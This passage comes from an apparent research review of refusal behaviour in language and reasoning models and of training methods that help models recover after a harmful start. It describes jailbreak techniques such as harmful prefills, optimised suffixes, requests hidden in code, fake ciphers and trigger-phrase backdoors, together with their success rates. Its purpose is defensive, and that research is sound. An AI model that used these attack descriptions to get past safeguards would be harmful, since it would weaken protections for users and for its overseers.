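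Training on harmful starts helped in both tests, but much less when the harmful text came after a safe opening. Training from the worst point nearly closed that gap and did about as well on harmful starts. Results with Llama 3.1 were similar or better. Gemma 2 also improved on harmful text after a safe opening, but did worse on harmful starts, where the attack success rate for 100 tokens rose from 22.6% to 29.2%.

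Lyu and colleagues didn't compare training from the worst of the 32 points with training from a random one, so it isn't clear how much choosing the worst point contributed. The benefit may come mainly from varying where the harmful text appears. The remedy also cut the success rate of attacks that add an optimised string to the request, from 34.5% to 2.5%. But the baseline was the original Llama 2 model, so simpler recovery training might have achieved much the same.

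In the tests in the table, an attack counted as successful if no refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so the success rates are subject to the usual errors of phrase matching. Lyu and colleagues report no scores for over-refusal or general ability, so the training's effect on either is unknown.

### Whether depth is the right concept

Lyu and colleagues think training should teach models to break away from harmful text wherever it appears. They argue that depth isn't the basic problem, because a model can refuse for many tokens and still continue harmful text that comes later. In Young's analysis, the effect of training depends on how much each token changes the expected harm, and that change need not be greatest at the start.

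*ShallowDefend* gives some support to this view. The effect of safety training in its model peaks near the decision about whether to answer, and overwriting that decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. In ordinary chat models, the first few tokens may matter so much mainly because the choice between refusing and helping usually happens there.

Depth is still useful for testing because tokens are easy to count, while the point at which a model settles on an answer is much harder to identify. The length of the harmful text also matters. Even after worst-point training, Llama 2's failure rate rose from 6.5% when responses started with 25 harmful tokens to 21.2% when they started with 100. The harmful passages in training were all 50 tokens long, so the model may have learned to recover mainly from passages of about that length.

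## Where reasoning models decide to refuse

A reasoning model writes a trace before it answers, so it could decide whether to refuse before the trace begins, during it, or as it moves from the trace to the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for this point by sampling many traces and answers. Two other studies tracked models' internal activity and found the critical moment at opposite ends of the trace. All three studies tested the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement.

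"Decide" can refer to the point from which the model reaches the same outcome every time it continues, or to the point at which researchers can predict the outcome from the model's internal activity. These two points may be far apart.

### Several answers from the same trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open models. Two, R1-8B (built on Llama) and R1-7B (built on Qwen), learned to reason by distillation, in this case supervised training on about 800,000 examples written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B learned from a larger Qwen3 model. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, which included training it to reason about safety rules in its trace.

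The main dataset had 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of them that Yamaguchi and colleagues added 500 more borderline ones for this comparison. Each model wrote five traces per request and five answers per trace. A judge model that couldn't see the trace scored refusals 0 and other answers up to 1, depending on how specific and convincing they were.

Yamaguchi and colleagues compare the standard deviation across all the answers to a request with the standard deviation across the answers that share a trace. In their example, a request has two traces. Every answer from one trace scores 0, and every answer from the other scores 1. The standard deviation within each trace is 0, but across all the answers it is 0.5, so the outcome depends entirely on which trace the model wrote. If each trace had led to equal numbers of 0s and 1s, both standard deviations would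 be 0.5, and the outcome would still be undecided when the trace ended.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers to a request | Standard deviation, answers from one trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning trace fixed roughly halved the variation in the two R1 models and removed 93% of it in GPT-OSS-20B. Part of this drop occurs because small groups tend to vary less. Suppose one of the 25 answers to a request scores 1 by chance and the rest score 0. The standard deviation is 0.196 across all 25 answers, but the average within traces is 0.08 (0.4 for the trace with the odd answer and 0 for the other four). That is a 59% drop even though the trace had no influence. The R1 figures therefore probably overstate how much the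 trace matters, but the drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

The results for some individual requests are also hard to explain by chance. For one request, R1-8B gave five answers from each of five traces. All the answers from three traces scored 0, and all the answers from the other two scored 1. If the trace made no difference and each answer had a 40% chance of complying, the probability that the answers would agree within every trace is about five in a million.

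If a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it, the outcome can't have been fully settled before the reasoning trace, because every run starts from the same internal state and differs only in random sampling. If the model always refuses, it might settle on refusal before the trace or reach that decision partway through every time.

### The first sentence or the whole trace

To find where the outcome settles, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut traces after each sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut. They tested R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on 32 requests each, choosing requests whose outcome varied a lot overall but hardly at all once the trace was fixed.

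The variation dropped sharply near the start of the trace in R1-8B, often after a single sentence, but declined more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues then gave R1-8B different first sentences for the same request and sampled 15 continuations of each. Two sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on R1-7B, perhaps because both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1, although nobody tested DeepSeek-R1 itself.

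This looks much like shallow safety alignment, but at the start of the reasoning trace. But it doesn't show how often the first sentence determines the outcome, because the 32 requests were chosen for their inconsistent results.

The contrast between the models could be real. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may learn to imitate the form of deliberation without its function. But GPT-OSS-20B is larger, and the two models faced different requests. The examples listed for R1-8B are plainly harmful, whereas those for GPT-OSS-20B include borderline cases, such as a post in favour of banning surrogacy, which any model may take longer to decide on. The plots also show position as a fraction of the trace, so a change that takes three sentences looks more gradual in a short trace than in a long one.

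### Predicting the outcome before the trace

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers) on the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B at the first token of the reasoning trace. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the probe ranked the refused one as more likely to be refused 84–95% of the time. A control that used only the identity of the first token did far worse. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near its end.

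Ri and colleagues also cut traces at different points and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight, their measure of how open the outcome remains is the average of

$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. After the first 20% of the trace it was already below 0.2, roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split.

Ri and colleagues averaged over a broad set of requests, while Yamaguchi and colleagues picked out those whose outcome was unsettled, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the gradual change in GPT-OSS-20B. If 90% of requests are settled from the start and the other 10% still have an even chance of refusal, the average is only about 0.09. The early probe is also compatible with the first-sentence result because it mostly distinguishes between requests, and doesn't show which of several traces for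 the same request will end in a refusal.

Reasoning traces can look more deliberative than they are. Ri and colleagues found that 15–34% of the traces they examined switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Most of these switches (71–92%, depending on the model) had no statistically significant effect on the answer. Turning the trace off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70–97% of requests.

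A similar pattern appears outside safety, in decisions about whether to use a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict a model's decision before it had written any of its reasoning. When they changed the decision by altering the model's internal activity, the reasoning that followed often justified the new one.

### A fall at the end of the trace

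Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, argue that many unsafe reasoning models are ready to refuse until just before they answer. They studied R1-7B, R1-8B and other distilled models, along with models such as QwQ and Phi-4-Reasoning that learned through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Their probe computes

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

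where $h$ is the model's internal state at one token, taken from its last layer, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. They trained it on the last token before the answer, where its accuracy was above 95%, and then applied it to every token of the request and trace.

On harmful requests, the refusal score in the less safe models rose and then levelled off at a similar height to that in safer models. It then fell steeply over the last few tokens, which mostly belong to the fixed marker that closes the trace. Yin and colleagues call this fall the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking had little or no cliff. Cutting the trace short made the cliff smaller and led to more refusals.

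Yin and colleagues traced the fall in the refusal score to a small number of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Turning off the 3% of heads that lowered the score most brought the attack success rate below 10%. They don't recommend this as a practical fix, because it can harm the model's other abilities and turning off too many heads can make its text incoherent.

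As a repair, they propose further training on selected examples. For each example, they subtract the score just before the answer from the highest score in the trace, and they keep the examples with the largest difference. Training on 700 of about 40,000 examples lowered the attack success rate on ordinary harmful requests from 32.0% to 5.0% in R1-8B and from 31.2% to 3.0% in R1-7B. Training on the full set lowered it slightly further, to 2.5% and 1.0%, but scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by two or more points, compared with a point or less for the 700. The gap in safety was wider on disguised requests, where the attack success rate was 6.0% for both models after training on the small set and 2.0% and 1.0% after training on the full one. Yin and colleagues report no result for 700 random examples, so it isn't clear how much the selection helped.

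The probe may detect harmful requests rather than an intention to refuse. In its training data, every refusal was a response to a harmful request and every non-refusal was a response to a harmless one, so a probe that detected only harmful requests would do just as well on that data. If this probe does the same, the high plateau shows that the model represents the request as harmful, not that it is about to refuse.

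*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) gives some evidence that a model can register a safety concern without deciding to refuse. While a medical model read clinical requests, signs of a safety concern appeared for 11 of the 14 harmful requests that it later refused, for the six harmful requests that it answered, and for none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of an explicit refusal mostly emerged only once the model began writing. The samples are small and come from one model, but the results fit the plateau well.

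A probe's results also depend on where in the reasoning trace researchers train it. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that a probe at the end of a trace may pick up what the model has just written, rather than anything present earlier. In the paper's task, where a model chooses whether to act or abstain, probes three-quarters of the way through the trace did little better than a text-only baseline, while probes at the end were nearly perfect. Yin and colleagues trained only at the end, so their scores for earlier tokens are harder to interpret than the score just before the answer.

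They also found their example refusals by searching the first 32 tokens of each response for stock phrases. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, a phrase list caught only 36% of refusals by R1-8B, one of the same models. The probe may therefore have learned mostly from refusals with conventional openings.

### A fall at the first token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, find the fall at the other end of the trace. They compared R1-7B, R1-8B and a 14-billion-parameter R1 model with ordinary chat models from the same families. From each chat model they extracted one direction of internal activity per layer, $v_l$, associated with refusal. They then measured how strongly the activity $h_{l,t}$ at each token $t$ pointed that way, averaged over the $L$ layers:

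$$S_t = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t} \cdot v_l$$

The scores of the reasoning and chat models stayed fairly close while the models processed a harmful request. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's score dropped while the chat model's remained high. The gap between them grew by 189% of the average size of the scores for R1-8B, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 20% for R1-7B.

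The size of the drop doesn't correspond to how unsafe a model is. R1-7B had by far the smallest drop of the three, yet it gave harmful answers to 49.2% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, compared with 37.3% for R1-8B. R1-8B's score also dropped on harmless requests.

The first token begins the answer in a chat model but the trace in a reasoning model, which may explain much of the drop. Yang and colleagues found the refusal directions partly by contrasting "I" with "Sure" as the first token of a chat model's answer. A reasoning model's first token was nearly always "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. A low score at that token may just mean that the model isn't about to write "I", so the drop alone doesn't show that the model has decided to comply.

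However, changing the first token does affect the outcome. When Yang and colleagues made R1-8B begin its trace with the single word "Safety", harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell to 4.5%. They then trained a new token for this position on 1,000 examples, keeping the rest of the model fixed. This token doesn't correspond to any word and consists of 4,096 adjustable numbers in R1-8B.

| Test | R1-8B | R1-7B | Qwen3-8B |
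|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | 37.3% → 2.2% | 49.2% → 4.8% | 5.8% → 0.0% |
| Attacks that add an optimised string | 62.0% → 25.3% | 64.5% → 16.0% | 43.5% → 8.3% |
| Disguised harmful requests | 50.8% → 23.2% | 52.7% → 24.9% | 39.8% → 16.4% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 5.2% → 11.6% | 13.2% → 37.2% | 1.6% → 11.2% |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics exam | 40.0% → 26.7% | 46.7% → 53.3% | 40.0% → 43.3% |

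Over-refusal rose in all three models. R1-8B's mathematics score fell sharply, but the exam has only 30 problems, and the fall was from 12 correct answers to 8. The other two models improved, one by two problems and the other by one. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, gives steadier evidence that performance declined, since all three models lost between about two and four points on it.

The token gave much less protection against stronger attacks, which still succeeded about a quarter of the time against R1-8B. Yang and colleagues suggest that such attacks make the request look less harmful before the trace begins. The token helps the model act on a danger it has recognised, so it can't help much when the model misses the danger.

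The token's position also mattered. When a token trained the same way was placed before the request, R1-8B gave harmful answers 41.9% of the time, slightly more often than with no token. Yang and colleagues used the same training settings for both positions, so the token at the front may have needed different settings.

The same tests include STAR-1, which retrains the whole model on 1,000 safety examples. It brought both R1 models below 0.5% on StrongREJECT, although over-refusal rose to 25.2% in R1-8B and 41.6% in R1-7B. So training on a small set of examples can produce very low StrongREJECT scores without a refusal-cliff probe to choose them.

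### Safety phrases at the start of reasoning

Several methods work at the same point with ordinary words. In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained models to begin their traces for harmful requests with an eight-token phrase about thinking of safety first, and left the rest of the trace out of this training. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 37.3% to 0.0% in R1-8B and from 49.2% to 10.4% in R1-7B. R1-8B sometimes repeated the phrase later in the trace without being trained to. On average, it wrote the phrase 0.22 times per mathematics problem, 1.71 times per StrongREJECT request, and more than eight times under one adaptive attack.

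Later tests showed that the phrase can make models refuse far too often. In Yang and colleagues' version of the trained method, over-refusal reached 74.8% in R1-8B and 54.8% in R1-7B, but only 9.2% in Qwen3-8B. Inserting the phrase without training raised R1-8B's over-refusal from 5.2% to 22.4%.

Ri and colleagues tested the untrained phrase on deliberately difficult requests. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, attack success fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, while over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. In Phi-4-Reasoning, over-refusal rose by more than twice as much as attack success fell. In GPT-OSS-20B, each measure changed by only about four points. The phrase seems mainly to make these models more likely to refuse, with little sign that it helps them tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

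One way to limit this drawback is to add a phrase only when the trace starts to look unsafe. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this with models that also take images. A separate model scores each reasoning step, and a low score triggers a short reminder to think safely. In one model, the attack success rate fell from 63.3% to 5.7%, while accuracy on visual mathematics problems barely changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%.

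Allowing reminders only in the first one to three steps was usually enough. The experiment always started at the first step, though, so it doesn't show that a later reminder would fail. Phrases that told the model to think again without mentioning safety didn't work. Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026), in *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, also got only small, mixed results from adding stock introductory sentences to safety-training data. Safe answers on StrongREJECT rose from 36% to 41% in R1-8B but fell from 6% to 5% in a smaller R1 model.

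*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains a model to decide whether to refuse even earlier, before it starts the trace. In its examples, the original model writes harmful reasoning followed by a harmful answer, while the trained model refuses immediately. These methods all try to prevent a bad trace or correct it early, but reinforcement learning can also train a model to recover from one.

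### Why the three studies disagree

| Study | Models behind the main finding | What it measured | What counts as a decision | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | R1-8B (distilled); GPT-OSS-20B (reinforcement learning) | Outcomes of repeated continuations | The outcome stops varying | Often the first sentence in R1-8B; gradually in GPT-OSS-20B |
| Yin and colleagues | Less safe models, including R1-7B and R1-8B | A probe trained on the last token before the answer | The probe's refusal score falls | The last few tokens of the trace |
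| Yang and colleagues | Three distilled R1 models | Activity along refusal directions taken from chat models | The score falls relative to the chat model's | The first token of the trace |

The two internal measures conflict on R1-8B. Yin and colleagues' score stays high through most of the trace, while Yang and colleagues' drops as soon as the trace begins. The model is the same, so most of the difference probably comes from measurement. One score may reflect how harmful the request seems, and the other how close the model is to opening an answer with a refusal. If so, both scores could be accurate, but neither would show when the model decides whether to refuse.

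The evidence that the opening matters in distilled models is stronger, because it doesn't depend on interpreting a probe. Yamaguchi and colleagues changed the first sentence, Yang and colleagues changed the first token, and both changes affected whether R1-8B refused.

The evidence for a separate decision at the end of the trace is weaker. Turning off attention heads made models safer, but the heads were off throughout the text, so the improvement may not have come from the last few tokens. The absence of a cliff in safer models is also partly a result of the method. Yin and colleagues trained the probe to predict the outcome at the end of the trace, so its score there should be high if the model is about to refuse and low if it is about to answer.

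Still, the finished trace may determine whether the model refuses less fully in some models than in others. With the trace fixed, R1-8B's scores had a standard deviation of 0.108, compared with 0.003 for GPT-OSS-20B. Their different training could explain the gap, but GPT-OSS-20B also refuses much more often, so its scores have less room to vary.

A better probe would be trained on several traces for the same request, some ending in a refusal and others in an answer. The harmfulness of the request would not vary, so the probe could succeed only by detecting something about the outcome. The requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected for their inconsistent results would suit this.

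## Training models to refuse after a harmful start

Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at changing course after it has begun a harmful answer or line of reasoning. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) pointed out that models seemed to lack a "course-correction" ability, so a response that opened by agreeing to a harmful request usually went on to fulfil it. Several groups have since trained models to follow harmful text with something safe, without training them to write the harmful text itself.

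### Recovery examples

In the simplest version, Qi and colleagues started from triplets of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They kept the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and appended the refusal, often in the middle of a sentence. The resulting text is incoherent, and ordinary training data contains almost nothing like it.

The training loss mixes these recovery examples with ordinary requests $x'$ and responses $y'$:

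$$0.2 \times \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(r \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_k)\big] + 0.8 \times \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The harmful tokens appear only as context, to the right of the bar, so the loss excludes them and training never makes them more likely. If the loss included them, the model would learn to start a harmful answer and then apologise. Half the time $k$ is 0, which makes the example an ordinary opening refusal, and otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100.

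Meta's training data for Llama 2 isn't public, so Qi and colleagues applied this as extra training to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used only 256 triplets. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy whose safety training they had undone wrote the harmful answers. The original model also wrote the responses to ordinary requests, to keep its everyday behaviour the same. Each batch had 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones, so ten passes through the triplets took 160 batches.

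The table shows attack success rates. The last two attacks each have two figures because Qi and colleagues tested them on two sets of requests.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful start, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful start, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Harmful start, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Harmful start, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
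| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

Recovery training nearly eliminated harmful continuations at these depths, all well within the 100 tokens the training covered. The gains against the other attacks varied more.

The optimised string still succeeded on 18.4% of the first set of requests, while supplying five harmful tokens succeeded on only 2.8%. This is surprising because the string is chosen to make an agreeable opening likely, and a model that can recover from a harmful opening should resist it well. Part of the gap arises because Qi and colleagues averaged the three most successful of ten attempts to find a string. The string may also work partly by making the request look harmless, which recovery training doesn't address.

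It is also unclear how much of the improvement against the last two attacks came from the harmful openings. Half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals, and Qi and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original, so extra safety training of any kind might have helped.

The model scored slightly lower on general helpfulness after this training. A judge preferred its responses to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. This score would largely miss any over-refusal.

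Recovery training gave limited protection against someone who fine-tunes the model to remove its safety training. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers, the original model gave harmful responses to 88.9% of test requests and the recovery-trained model to 55.2%. When the fine-tuning instead trained the models to obey harmful requests containing a secret phrase, the original model gave harmful responses to 90.9% of requests with the phrase and the recovery-trained model to 80.0%. The benefit was much clearer when fine-tuning weakened safety by accident. Fine-tuning on a harmless summarising task raised the original model's rate of harmful responses to 23.4%, compared with 2.1% for the recovery-trained model.

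### A refusal at every position

With 256 harmful answers and 100 possible depths, there are 25,600 places where a recovery example could begin its refusal. Ten passes through the data cover at most about 1,280 of them. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* proposes a method called decoupled refusal training, which covers every position in each harmful answer. Its loss for one triplet has two parts:

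$$-\log P(r \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_k) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log P(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_{t-1})$$

The first part is a recovery example, except that $k$ can be anything up to the full length of the harmful answer. The second part trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next token at every position in the harmful answer. During training, a model computes its predictions for all positions in a text at once, so a 200-token harmful answer provides 200 examples of stopping with roughly the computation needed for one.

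Again, no harmful token is the target, so none gets a gradient that would make it more likely. The second part makes the harmful answer less likely at each step, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and "sorry" takes a larger share. The sum also includes $t = 1$, where the model hasn't yet written anything, so the method trains opening refusals too. The first part is needed to teach the model how to continue a refusal, since the second part teaches only the first word.

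The researchers applied the method to base models from the LLaMA3 and Mistral families, using 60,000 ordinary examples and 3,000 harmful requests. For each request, GPT-3.5 wrote a refusal, and a LLaMA3 model whose safety training they had undone wrote a harmful answer. For comparison, they trained the same base models with 6,000 ordinary safety examples, so that both versions saw the same number of responses. People judged whether the trained models' answers were harmful.

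The next table gives attack success rates for LLaMA3-70B, with each part of the loss tested separately. The last row is a plain average of the six attacks.

| Type of attack | Ordinary safety training | With harmful openings | With "sorry" at every position | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request hidden in a coding task | 86.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Request reworded by another model | 76.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
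| Stock role-play prompts | 41.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Pretended cipher with harmful examples | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Turn markers removed, so the model just continues a text | 95.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Prompts found by automatic search | 74.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| Average | 70.6% | 47.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |

Training on harmful openings helped most against attacks that left the model in the middle of a text it had to continue. It did not help against requests hidden in code or reworded by another model. Most of the improvement came from training the model to predict "sorry" at every position.

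The coding attack shows why the position of a refusal can matter. The harmful request appears only as the model completes the program, so there may be little to refuse at the first token. A model that has learned to refuse only at the start of its response is already past that point when the request becomes readable.

The researchers also trained LLaMA3-70B with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. The attack that removes turn markers then succeeded 25.0% of the time, the same rate the table shows for harmful openings alone. This was the lowest rate among the five existing methods they tried. The coding attack still succeeded 73.0% of the time against the best of those five. This fits the ablation, since recovery examples are essentially the first part of the loss.

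Preference tuning with DPO on the same safe and harmful answers lowered the success rate of most attacks, particularly the pretended cipher, but not the coding attack. So including harmful answers in the training data isn't enough by itself. It also seems to matter that the loss specifies where to stop, whereas DPO only compares the probabilities of complete responses.

The method also worked on LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, which already had Meta's full safety training, cutting average attack success from 34.9% to 2.2%. For Mistral's 8×7B model, the results in the paper's table average 77.1% before and 12.6% after, although its text gives 79.1% and 8.7%. The safety data was entirely in English, but the trained LLaMA3-70B also stayed safe on crime-related requests in French, Spanish, German and Chinese.

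### The cost in harmless requests

The average score of the model trained from base LLaMA3-70B fell from 81.9 to 81.4 on tests of mathematics, knowledge and general instructions. The Instruct version's fell further, from 89.3 to 87.0. These tests contain few requests that look dangerous, so they don't reveal the method's main drawback, which is that the model refuses more harmless requests. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, over-refusal rose from 18.8% to 64.0%.

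That rise isn't surprising, because the loss rewards "sorry" at thousands of positions across the harmful answers, and the model learns when to leave the word out only from the ordinary examples. If few of those examples mention killing a process or shooting a photograph, the model can lower its loss by stopping whenever it sees such wording.

Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data reduced over-refusal to 18.0% but raised average attack success from 8.8% to 13.2%. That is a good trade if the result holds on other prompts. But the researchers measured over-refusal on the remaining XSTest prompts, which are similar in style to the 200 used in training, so it may well be higher on other borderline requests.

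A refusal that can begin anywhere also has more chances to begin by mistake. Suppose a model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.0001 at each token of a harmless 500-token answer. The chance that it breaks off at some point is

$$1 - 0.9999^{500} \approx 0.05$$

or about one answer in twenty. The over-refusal test always took the most probable token, so it would not have caught interruptions like this. They would appear only with ordinary random sampling, and more often in long answers than in short ones.

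### Preference pairs that reward earlier correction

DPO can also teach the timing of a refusal if the preference pairs differ in timing. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) built such pairs in *Course-Correction*, an early attempt to train models to refuse after a harmful start. For each of 50,000 harmful requests, they ranked six responses from best to worst. A fully safe response ranked first, then four that began harmfully and switched to a correction after about one, two, three and four fifths of the harmful answer, and finally the complete harmful answer. Pairing each response with every other gave 15 pairs per request, or 750,000 in total.

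Xu and colleagues made the corrected responses by cutting each harmful answer at a punctuation mark, adding a phrase that begins a refusal, and having Llama-2-7B-Chat continue from there. They picked the phrase at random from a list so that the model would not learn to rely on a single wording.

In 10 of the 15 pairs, the better response contains harmful text. This doesn't train the model to write that text, because the worse response begins with the same words. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so the shared opening cancels out. The model therefore learns to prefer correcting itself at that point over continuing the harmful text. This has much the same effect as leaving harmful tokens out of the loss in the other methods.

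Xu and colleagues report that training on these pairs made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B better at correcting themselves and more resistant to four kinds of attack, without reducing general performance.

They also measured how often ten existing models corrected themselves when continuing from the first 10 to 80 tokens of 500 harmful answers. The average rates ranged from 10.3% for the smallest Qwen2 model to 96.3% for Llama 3 8B. Size didn't explain the differences, since Qwen2-7B corrected itself 85.5% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter version only 18.2%. Some models had therefore learned to recover without any of these methods, or at least their developers hadn't described using one.

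The figure for Llama 3 is hard to reconcile with Bach and colleagues' finding that long harmful starts succeeded on 90.1% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies used different Llama releases and different harmful starts, but the way Xu and colleagues measured corrections may matter more. They looked for a correction in the next 32 tokens, so a response that added a warning and then resumed the harmful answer could have counted as corrected.

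### Rewarding recovery in reasoning models

In all of these methods, the model learns a refusal that someone else wrote. Peng and colleagues instead let the model write its own recovery and scored the result. RECAP, their reinforcement learning method with flawed starts, gave nearly perfect safety scores after unsafe reasoning.

1. For half of the safety prompts, the researchers put 500 words of flawed reasoning at the start of the trace. On a harmful prompt, this reasoning leans towards helping. On a harmless prompt that sounds risky, it leans towards refusing.
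2. The model continues the trace and writes an answer, 16 times for each prompt.
3. Other models score only the final answers, for safety on harmful prompts and for helpfulness on harmless ones.
4. Training makes the model's own tokens more likely in continuations that scored above the group's average, and less likely in the others.

Let $\ell$ be the number of injected tokens, $T_i$ the length of response $i$ and $A_i$ its score relative to the group. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the new probability of token $t$ divided by its probability before the update, and $N$ the number of tokens that the model wrote itself. Training then maximises

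$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{16} \sum_{t=\ell+1}^{T_i} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 0.8, 1.28)\, A_i\big)$$

The inner sum starts at $\ell + 1$, so the injected reasoning gets no gradient. The clip function limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability much more than that in one update.

Suppose four of the 16 continuations recover and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each recovery has a relative score of 1.73 and each failure has a relative score of −0.58. RECAP discards prompts on which all 16 fail, so the model must already recover occasionally before RECAP can train it to recover reliably.

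The training set had 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless but risky-sounding ones, and 3,000 mathematics problems with no flawed reasoning. To get the unsafe reasoning, Peng and colleagues sampled five traces from R1-7B for each harmful prompt and used a safety classifier to choose an unsafe one. For the overcautious reasoning, they first trained a copy of R1-7B on safety data alone, which made it refuse too much.

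The table compares the original models with versions trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and versions trained with RECAP, all on the same prompts. Nothing was injected in these tests. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | R1-8B: original | Ordinary | RECAP | R1, 14 billion: original | Ordinary | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% | 34.4% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
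| Safe answers, attacks written by experts | 60.8% | 68.9% | 86.8% | 57.9% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
| Helpful answers, XSTest | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Helpful answers, harmless versions of the expert prompts | 90.0% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| Correct answers, 500 mathematics problems | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

Unlike decoupled refusal training, RECAP improved safety without increasing over-refusal, probably in part because the model had to correct excessive caution as well as harmful reasoning, so always refusing would not have scored well. Training on harmless prompts with overly cautious reasoning may not be essential, though. In a smaller experiment that injected reasoning for half of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, R1-8B gave helpful answers to 92.0% of XSTest prompts, compared with 90.4% after ordinary reinforcement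 learning.

The gains don't seem to depend on one judge. Three people rated 250 responses from the two training methods and found 82.0% safe after ordinary training and 92.8% after RECAP. GPT-4o's figures were within one percentage point of theirs. RECAP also did better than a method that trains the model to discard its text and restart.

Peng and colleagues then tested whether repeated pressure would make the model's answers less safe. They injected flawed reasoning, let the model respond, told it to ignore the discussion so far, and injected the same reasoning again. Over one, two and three rounds, the share of safe answers was 98.7%, 98.1% and 97.4% for RECAP, and 79.2%, 70.3% and 69.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Three rounds is modest pressure, and the message between rounds was always the same.

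RECAP also generalised to attacks that change only the request. When requests were hidden in code, R1-8B gave safe answers 52% to 63% of the time after ordinary training, depending on the type of code, and 79% to 85% of the time after RECAP. For optimised strings, the rate rose from 71.0% to 88.1%. After RECAP, about one in eight attacks using optimised strings still succeeded, as did up to about one in five of those hidden in code.

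RECAP takes far more computing than training on recovery examples. Training R1-8B used 32 GPUs, while Qi and colleagues used four on a single machine. Most of the extra computing comes from reinforcement learning in general, which a developer may already be using. Peng and colleagues describe response lengths after RECAP and ordinary training as comparable. That is true of most of their tests, but on openly harmful requests the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 554 tokens after RECAP and 371 after ordinary training.

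### Refusing later or recognising harm sooner

When a tester supplies a harmful start to a response, the opening is fixed, so the model can only be safe by refusing later. In most other attacks, the model writes its own opening. Training it to refuse after a harmful start might help against these attacks either by making it stop partway through a harmful response or by making it better at recognising harmful requests, so that it refuses at once.

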